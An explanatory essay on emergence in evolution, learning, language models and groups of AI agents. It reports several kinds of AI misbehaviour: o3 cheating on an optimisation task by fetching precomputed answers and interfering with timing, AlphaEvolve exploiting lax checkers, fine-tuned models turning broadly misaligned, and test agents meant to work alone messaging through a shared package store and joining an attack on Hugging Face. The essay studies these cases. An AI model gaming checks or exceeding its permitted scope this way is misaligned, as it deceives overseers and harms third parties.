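Peter Krčah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures jumped, but others grew into tall towers and stood still. Krčah then scored each creature by how far above the ground the block that started lowest rose. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. At the start of the test it kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air, so it scored very well without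 jumping.

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to cope with damage, so they evolved a large collection of ways to walk, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The search found a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground, which had seemed impossible. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. Such a gait is useful for a robot that may break a foot.

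The same kind of search produced both solutions, and both surprised the people who ran it. Krčah wanted jumping but his score measured something else, while Cully and colleagues wanted variety and got more than they expected.

Lehman and colleagues warn that such results look obvious once explained, so readers tend to underrate how surprising they were. Their collection is also biased toward surprise, because they chose the best stories from those that people volunteered. It therefore shows that surprises occur in many kinds of experiment, but not how often.

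### Learning: hide-and-seek

In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. For the first 40 per cent of each game the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

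The agents began by acting at random. After each batch of games, the learning program made actions more likely if they had led to a better score than expected. No points depended on touching a box or a ramp. Over several hundred million games the teams went through this sequence:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. Hiders pushed boxes together and locked them to make a shelter.
3. Seekers pushed a ramp against the shelter and climbed over the wall.
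4. Hiders took the ramps away and locked them before the seekers could move.
5. Seekers moved a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, and rode it to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes and ramps before the seekers could move.

The ride, which OpenAI called box surfing, was possible because agents in the simulator could propel themselves even when they were not standing on the floor. An agent on top of a box could therefore grip it and move it along. Other tricks relied on errors in the simulated physics. Hiders learned to force ramps out through the arena's walls, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. In versions with no penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

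Learning explains how each team improved, but the order in which the strategies appeared also depended on interaction between the teams. Hiders had no reason to lock ramps until seekers started climbing them, and each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. Baker and colleagues wrote the scoring rules and the physics but did not specify this sequence in either.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, made a famous unexpected move without any error to exploit. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, though professionals usually prefer the third or fourth line at that stage. Commentators at first wondered whether the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

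AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions and then improved by playing against itself. One of its neural networks suggested plausible moves, another estimated who would win from a given position, and a search looked ahead along the promising lines. The program estimated that a human would have about a one in 10,000 chance of playing move 37, but it played the move because the search rated the resulting positions highly.

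The rules of Go completely define a win, and AlphaGo's training used those rules to score its games. The score therefore matched the aim and left no loopholes to exploit, so an odd-looking move with a high rating was likely to be a good one.

### The same two outcomes in 2025 and 2026

Systems built on language models now apply evolution and learning to harder problems. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines the two. A language model proposes changes to a program, a separate program scores the result, and the best versions go back to the model as starting points.

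AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for smaller matrices that, applied twice, uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers. An earlier DeepMind program had reached 47 in 2022, but only for a special arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

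Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers. For a table with 1,024 rows and columns, applying the method five times over takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 282 million, which is nearly 10 per cent fewer. Running time may not fall by the same proportion, because additions and moving data also take time.

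Within weeks, in June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic improved the result by turning AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs no complex numbers. Others pointed out that Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needed only 46 multiplications. But his method relies on a × b equalling b × a, which holds for single numbers but not for blocks. It therefore can't be applied repeatedly to larger tables, and it doesn't make AlphaEvolve's result less significant.

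AlphaEvolve can also surprise its users by exploiting flaws in the programs that check its answers. Later in 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 math problems, and Tao reported that it was very good at finding such flaws. For example, if a checker was too forgiving about rounding, AlphaEvolve could return an answer that scored well without solving the problem. The team had to write stricter checkers.

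A strict checker is harder to write for ordinary software work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not regard its figures as robust.

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 20 tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves eight properly, passes four by cheating and fails eight. Its time horizon then depends on how METR counts the cheating. If cheating counts as success, the model's success rate is 60 per cent and its horizon is longer than eight hours. If cheating counts as failure, the rate is 40 per cent and the horizon is shorter than eight hours. If METR drops the four attempts, the rate is 8 out of 16 and the horizon is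 eight hours. Someone who wants the work done would naturally count cheating as failure, but this can understate the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly.

METR had described such cheating a year earlier. It asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a piece of code run faster. In some attempts, o3 searched for the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 in ten trials whether the user wanted this, and it answered no every time, so a lack of information about the user's wishes doesn't explain the cheating.

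### Why a goal leaves room for both

Designers use a score because it ranks results without specifying the method, which is left to the search. Ronald and Sipper write that people want "smart" machines for tasks they can't fully specify but will recognise when they see them done. They also note that the fitness function for an evolved robot usually describes the behaviour an observer would see, such as avoiding obstacles, while the designer programs the sensors and motors.

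Any method that scores well can then turn up, including methods the designer would have rejected. Researchers use the term specification gaming for cases where a system satisfies the literal statement of a goal without achieving what its designers intended. For example, a test of a sorting program might supply the numbers 3, 1, 2 and check only that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. The output 1, 2, 3 passes, but so does an empty list, and Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair tool that found that solution. If the test also requires three numbers, 7, 7, 7 passes. To rule out every wrong answer, the test must require the original numbers in order.

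For sorting, the tester can complete the test with one more line. Nobody can write a complete test for "write reliable software" or "walk well", because people judge these by many standards they have never listed. Krčah's second score closed one loophole but opened another. The search has no information about what a score was meant to measure, so it treats a loophole the same way as an invention.

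This may explain why people judge the same technique so differently. Move 37 and the 48 multiplications came from tasks where a computer can check success exactly, while the somersaulting creature and o3's shortcut came from tasks where the score was a substitute for what people wanted. A stronger search helps with the first kind of task but can make results worse on the second, because it is better at finding ways to raise the score without doing what people wanted.

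### Is this only optimisation?

A sceptic may say that the word "emergence" is unnecessary here, because the designer wrote a score and the computer searched for something that did well on it. In *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, Li, Ren and Lu (2026) distinguish emergence from optimisation in this way. They count ant colonies and drone swarms as self-organising emergence, but class trained policies, the learned rules by which an agent chooses its actions, as engineering optimisation that people design from the top down.

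This is partly right, since "the score rewarded a raised foot" explains why Krčah's creature fell over much better than "it emerged" does. But only the score came from the top down. An engineer who knows that a program maximises its score can expect something that scores well, but she can't tell from that alone whether it will be a jump, a tower or a somersault.

Optimisation doesn't rule out emergence either. Natural selection shaped the rules that ants follow, but Li and colleagues still reasonably count ant colonies as emergent, because a trail comes from ants responding to one another. Optimisation explains how people or nature found a behaviour, but the behaviour itself may still work through interaction.

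| Case | What people specified | What nobody specified | Does a score explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck-gathering robots | A rule for dropping pucks | How small clusters merge into one | No, there was no score |
| Kilobots | The shape and the rules | Jams and ragged edges | No, there was no score |
| Thompson's circuit | A test with two tones | Use of the chip's physical quirks | Why it survived, but not how it works |
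| Hide-and-seek | Points for staying hidden or finding | Tools and the order of strategies | Each team's gains, but not the sequence |
| Move 37 | Winning at Go | The move | Largely, together with the search |

Calling move 37 "emergent" adds little to calling it "unforeseen", which is the clearer word. The term is more informative for the heap of pucks, because no search was involved and the heap is explained by repeated collisions between robots and clusters. Explaining the arms race in hide-and-seek takes both optimisation and interaction, since each team was optimising but neither had an arms race as its goal.

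The distinction helps when something goes wrong. If a machine has exploited its score, its builders can change the score, check the result in another way, or restrict what the machine may do. None of this would have helped Beckers and colleagues when a fourth robot slowed the work, because their robots had no score to correct. Each robot was following its rules properly, so the remedy was to remove one.

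## Emergent abilities in large language models

Large language models are another case in which people specify a score and a search finds the method. During training, a program adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Large models can add, translate and answer exam questions, although nobody programs them to do so. In 2022 AI researchers began to call some of these abilities "emergent", in a narrower sense than "unprogrammed".

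### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) proposed the definition that most later papers use: an ability is emergent if large models have it and small ones don't. Accuracy stays close to guessing as models grow, then rises sharply at some size. Extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

This was puzzling because a model's overall progress is predictable. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that individual abilities need not follow the same curve. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The model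 with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

Wei and colleagues collected many similar cases. One involves Word in Context, a test in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

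The model size at which an ability appears can vary between families of models, unlike the freezing point of water. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, possibly because PaLM's training data were better. A threshold of 175 billion parameters therefore applies only to the family in which it was observed.

### How a metric can create a jump

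In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
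|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Between the first two rows, the model's accuracy on single tokens less than doubles, but its score for complete answers rises nearly nineteenfold. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

The same arithmetic makes the addition result look much less abrupt. If each answer had three tokens, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to getting about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of individual tokens right. The largest model is also more than 13 times the size of the middle one, so part of the apparent jump comes from not testing any models between those sizes.

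Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, counting how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right. With this scoring, the jumps became gradual improvements. They also used larger test sets, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With enough questions, even the small models scored above chance.

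"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Neither rule gives credit for a near miss.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, finding that loss improved on six tasks while accuracy was still close to chance. But they thought scoring could not be the full explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. This argument is weak on its own, since a multiple-choice score does not change when the right option moves from a distant second to a close second.

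### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Better replies came from researchers who used a gradual metric and still found a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested models at many points during their training, using MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and a similar Chinese exam. It measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount. This probability stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain value, and then it rose.

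Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. This would help explain how a smaller, better-trained model can have an ability that a larger one lacks. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities, so loss does not fully predict a model's abilities either.

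Others object to the gradual metric that Schaeffer and colleagues chose for arithmetic. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model answers 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that this metric correlates poorly with exact match, which is probably what people care about. These are good reasons not to grade arithmetic this way, but they weaken the original argument less, because it requires only that the answers improve steadily in some way that exact match conceals.

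A third explanation is chance. Training starts from random settings, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that otherwise identical models can end up in two separate groups, one that has learned a task and one that hasn't. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on tasks such as counting. The probability of success rose gradually with model size.

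Suppose that successful models score 90 per cent and unsuccessful ones 10 per cent, and that the chance of success rises from 20 to 60 per cent as models grow. The average score then rises from 26 to 58 per cent, although each model still scores either 10 or 90. A developer who trains only one model of each size may therefore see a jump from 10 to 90. The two groups still appear when a continuous metric is used, so strict scoring does not cause the split.

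According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks in 2025 and found no sharp transition on any of them. But pooling models with different designs and training data could hide jumps that happen at a different model size in each family.

Apparent emergence can also depend on the prompt. Lu and colleagues tested models of the GPT-3 era on 22 tasks without giving them worked examples in the prompt. The models beat chance by a clear margin on only two tasks, one that depended on memory and one that depended on grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed new abilities came largely from in-context learning, the use of examples supplied in the prompt. The finding may not apply to the much stronger models released since, but it shows that a model's benchmark score can jump without the model gaining a new ability specific to that task.

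As of 2026, it was still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and in a model's internal representations during a single training run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a claimed jump still appears with other metrics, subsets of the questions and prompts, and whether anyone can identify a mechanism behind it.

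### Why a jump is not enough

Krakauer and colleagues regard the mechanism as the main issue. They require coarse-graining for any claim of emergence, so they want researchers to find a few summary variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour without reference to individual parameters or activations (the values the network computes as it processes a text).

A jump in accuracy or an observer's surprise does not show that a system can be described by a simpler set of variables. For example, a half-written program may go from failing every test to passing them all when the programmer adds the last loop, without developing a simpler level of description.

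Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that "emergence" usually applies when at least some of them hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a short description.
- The system changes abruptly as something like temperature varies, and the new state has its own description.
- The system forms a compressed internal representation and uses it.
- It develops a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet.
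- What it acquires from one task helps it with quite different ones.

They want stronger evidence of emergence in language models than in physical systems because the order comes from a different source. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce a complex whole. For example, silicon and oxygen atoms form quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in complex structure from its surroundings by learning or evolving, as brains and economies do.

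Language models belong firmly in the second group. The atoms in quartz were not trained, but a language model learns from text that contains many sums, and training adjusts each of its parameters individually. The model might therefore store an ability to add piece by piece, with no simpler level of description. The case for calling a model's abilities emergent is weaker when its training text contains more information about the world.

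This does not rule out emergence. Krakauer and colleagues put ant trails, flocks and Hopfield's memory network in the knowledge-in group, but accept that each has a short description of the whole. However, researchers have to look inside a trained system to find such a description.

Their definition is less useful to a developer who wants to know what the next model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues worried that harmful abilities might appear without warning in larger models. This danger would be the same whether or not anyone found summary variables inside the models.

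### The model that learned Othello

Krakauer and colleagues discuss one small model that might meet their standard. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They reported that they could still read the state of the board from the model's activations, and that altering this internal board changed the moves it predicted.

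The legal moves in Othello depend only on the position of the discs and whose turn it is, so a model that tracks the 64 squares and the turn can ignore the order of the earlier moves. A representation of the board that forms inside one model is emergent in a different sense from that of Wei and colleagues, whose definition depends on comparing models of different sizes.

Krakauer and colleagues call the internal board a possible example of emergence but do not conclude that it is one. They cite a study that concluded the board amounted to a large "bag of heuristics". If so, the model might apply hundreds of narrow rules, each linking a few moves to the state of one square, and the apparent board would be only the sum of their results. They also think there is only weak evidence that the model uses the board to choose its moves.

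### Summary variables in later models

The clearest success so far is a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small transformer that had learned an even simpler task, adding numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network represents each number as a position on several circles and adds by combining rotations. A handful of rotation speeds account for nearly all of its performance. This is the kind of mechanism that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The network's accuracy on new sums rose suddenly late in training, but the circuit responsible had been growing gradually beforehand, so an abrupt rise in accuracy can follow a slow internal change.

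Large models are much harder to summarise. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who found in 2025 that explaining even simple responses seemed to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". In July 2026, however, Gurnee and colleagues at the same company reported a more compact structure, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea from a neuroscience theory that many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and that information becomes available for speech and reasoning once it enters a shared workspace.

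For each token in a language model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. Usually no more than about 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

These few patterns have a large effect on the answers. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed such an unstated middle step, a swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in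 Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

They then compared these patterns with the rest of the model's representation of the same concept. Swapping the word patterns changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when they held the word patterns fixed. In these tasks, a small summary of the representation therefore accounts for most of the effect on the answer, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

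The same patterns work across different tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This fits the generalisation condition, though not completely. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

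Much of what the model does bypasses this workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers' method also misses concepts that need more than one token.

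These results meet part of the demand. Gurnee and colleagues have found summary variables and shown by intervention that the model uses them. They have no theory that predicts the model's answers from those variables alone, because getting from "ant" to "6" still takes the rest of the network. They also have not shown that the workspace appears at the same model size as any of the jumps that Wei and colleagues reported. Berti and colleagues, who adopt the stricter standard, note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it.

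### Emergent misalignment

AI researchers also use "emergent" for a kind of misbehaviour that has little to do with a model's size. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on answers containing computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a version of the open model Qwen built for coding. Betley and colleagues called it emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

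In their control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the same insecure code came with the explanation that it was for a security course. The effect therefore depended on whether the examples showed an assistant giving bad code to someone who had not asked for it, and not on the flawed code alone.

Later studies found the effect with other models and subjects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect occurs even when fine-tuning adjusts only a single, extremely small add-on to the model.

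Percentages of misaligned answers from different studies are hard to compare. Researchers usually have another model grade the answers and count those that score below some threshold as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the rate shifts substantially when the grading model or the threshold changes. A low score can also reflect a general loss of ability rather than misalignment.

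One proposed mechanism is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. Training text contains many careless and malicious speakers. A model can fit the examples of insecure code by learning a narrow coding habit, or by shifting towards the sort of speaker who would write them, which affects its answers on every subject.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a small set of activation patterns, shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data, that existed in the model before any fine-tuning. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate, which increased with the amount added, up to 45.4 per cent.

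A finding by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* fits this account. The activations that a question produced before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. But the explanation is not settled. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the process as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats the reason such narrow training has such broad effects as an open question.

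Emergent misalignment doesn't fit the definition of Wei and colleagues, because it appears when the training changes rather than when the model grows. It doesn't fit Calo's definition either, because the behaviour is unpredictable but not useful. The name originally referred to the surprise of training a model for one narrow behaviour and getting a much wider one that nobody had specified.

If the evidence for a shared persona holds up, however, the persona would also be a good candidate for emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it. A few internal variables would explain misbehaviour on many unrelated subjects, and changing them would change the behaviour. This would be knowledge-in emergence, because the model acquired the persona from its training text. The behaviour would also be less surprising, since a developer could check those variables during fine-tuning, before the model gave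 anyone a harmful answer.

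## Emergent behaviour in groups of AI agents

Groups of software agents resemble Johnson's central cases in having many parts that respond to one another, whereas a robot or a language model is usually a single machine. The agents may be trading programs with a few fixed rules, or language models that read messages, make plans and write replies. Language models are harder to compare with ants because they can read about what the group is doing.

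### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares plunged within minutes to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss in about twenty minutes. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their staffs' joint report that September. It gives this sequence:

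1. At 2:32 pm an investment fund's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, bought many of these contracts at first. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their holdings.
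3. The high-frequency programs then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell by 1.7 per cent.
4. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.
5. Meanwhile many programs that traded individual shares had withdrawn from the market. With few real offers left, some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000.

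The 9 per cent rule made the feedback worse. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next is 1,800. If traders then resell the same contracts to one another until volume reaches 100,000, the target rises to 9,000, even though no new buyer has appeared.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, soon disputed the emphasis on the fund, saying that the fund's orders made up less than 9 per cent of the volume while it was selling and that more than half went through as the market was rising. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders. But Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who studied the order book millisecond by millisecond, judged it highly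 unlikely that his orders had caused the crash and found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

This dispute is mainly about what set off the fall. Whatever it was, no program contained an instruction to crash the market. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) describes the general problem that a group of agents can produce a harmful result even when each behaves as intended, because each acts only on local information.

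The crash is still a borderline case of emergence by Johnson's standard. He excluded fads and crime waves because they create no order, and a rush to sell looks much like them.

### Populations that agree on a name

A shared convention is a better example because it creates order. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models would develop one without being told to. They used populations of 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, a program drew two agents at random, and each agent chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both agents' scores rose if the letters matched and fell if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five encounters but not the fact that it belonged to a population.

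At first, paired agents seldom chose the same letter. Then one letter spread until every agent used it. This took about fifteen rounds for three of the four models tested, and longer for Llama 2, the oldest. Populations of 200 agreed at a similar speed. As with ants choosing between two equal branches, the letter they settled on could differ between runs.

Some letters won much more often than others, although no letter was better than another. This was partly because agents overwhelmingly picked A from the start when the list contained the whole alphabet. Without A, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference on their first move, but their populations still favoured particular letters.

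Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias in a simpler game with two letters, M and Q. In one set of data, agents kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after matching their partner and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after failing to match. Agents first treated the two letters differently at the third encounter. After one pair of failures, they chose M with a probability of 0.85. When the researchers swapped the letters in that history, agents chose Q with a probability of 0.45. M therefore won slightly more of the later encounters, and each success made it more likely to win again.

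Ashery and colleagues' description of this as collective bias without individual bias is true only of agents with an empty memory. An agent choosing between two letters can have only 16 possible histories after two encounters, so a researcher could give each history to a single agent and find the preference without a group. The bias is therefore at most weakly emergent. It still matters to developers, because testing a model with an empty memory would miss it.

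Once a population had settled, the researchers introduced agents that always used the other letter. If this committed minority was large enough, everyone else switched. If it was too small, the old convention survived alongside the minority's letter. The minority needed to be larger when the established letter was one that tended to win anyway, and the required size also varied widely between models. In theoretical models, the threshold is between 10 and 40 per cent, and an experiment with people supported a figure of 25 per cent.

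Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might have recognised a well-known game from their training text and reproduced its usual outcome. Ashery's group maintained in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that populations of language models can show emergent dynamics of their own. The objection is strong against the claim that the agents invented the idea of converging on one letter, but weaker as an explanation of which letter they chose, since published studies could hardly reveal what a given population would adopt after a series of random meetings. Researchers could test the objection further by disguising the game so that a model is unlikely to recognise it.

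### When copying is not enough

To settle on a shared name, agents only need to do the same thing. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) chose a task in which identical behaviour usually fails. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and don't know one another's guesses or how many agents there are.

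Suppose ten agents must each say a whole number, and the numbers must add up to 103. If they all say 10, the total of 100 is too low, and if they all then say 11, the total of 110 is too high. Identical agents can alternate between these totals forever. They succeed only if they don't all say the same number, for example if three say 11 and seven say 10.

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents. Each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so a group of 15 had little more than a third of the odds of a group of three. He then randomly assigned groups of ten to three conditions. The control groups got only the rules. In the second condition, each agent also had a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. In the third, agents had personas and were told to think about what the others might do.

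To measure coordination, Riedl used the approach of Mediano and colleagues, which compares a whole with its individual parts. One of his tests calculates

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X_k now; V next)

V is the group's total error, and X_k is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. If two coins preserve only whether they match from one step to the next, S is 1 − 0 = 1. If both coins show the same face and never change, that face provides 1 bit about its own future, but each coin also provides that bit, so S is 1 − 2 = −1. Duplication among agents can therefore lower S even when they really are coordinating, so Riedl also examined pairs and triplets.

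He compared the scores with those from two kinds of scrambled data. In one, he shuffled which agent had made which guess, which removes any stable roles. In the other, he shifted the agents' records in time, which preserves each agent's own habits but breaks the coordination between them. If an effect really comes from roles or coordination, it should shrink when the scrambling removes them.

The control groups showed signs of synergy, meaning information available only from the agents taken together, but little alignment with the goal. Personas produced stable differences between agents, but the added instruction was needed to make those differences complement one another in a way that served the task. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which discusses the experiment, reports that neither synergy nor shared alignment predicted success by itself,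 but the two together did. A positive synergy score is therefore poor evidence that a group is working well.

Riedl did not test whether ten agents do better than one. His prompt supplied part of the organisation but did not assign the agents' roles, such as guessing high.

In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) removed the goal as well. His agents each controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels on a shared canvas and could see the whole canvas. With no other constraint, 25 agents drew separate, elaborate designs that formed no common pattern. When Auber limited how much they could describe, they began to converge, and some attracted more attention than others. In the last phase, agents also predicted what the canvas would look like and could see which of them predicted best. The better predictors gained followers, and a rough hierarchy formed.

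Auber calls the experiments preliminary, but he also suggests that hierarchy is an unavoidable property of such systems. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the last phase combined a visible ranking with imitation that favoured some agents over others, which encourages a hierarchy. A useful control would show agents false rankings. If they followed whoever appeared at the top, the display would explain the hierarchy better than the quality of the predictions does.

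### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group formed during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running on tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran this model. Most of the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

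The group began with an agent that was stuck on its task. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires, and this agent had been given one of them. It noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages, and that it could leave a message there in the name of a folder. On 8 July it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Leaving a message in the shared store resembles stigmergy among ants, but these agents' traces contained questions, plans and reasons.

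About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a larger budget. The founder shared its notes with the new agent, which began handing out work, though nobody at OpenAI had appointed it. METR estimates that while it was active, it issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

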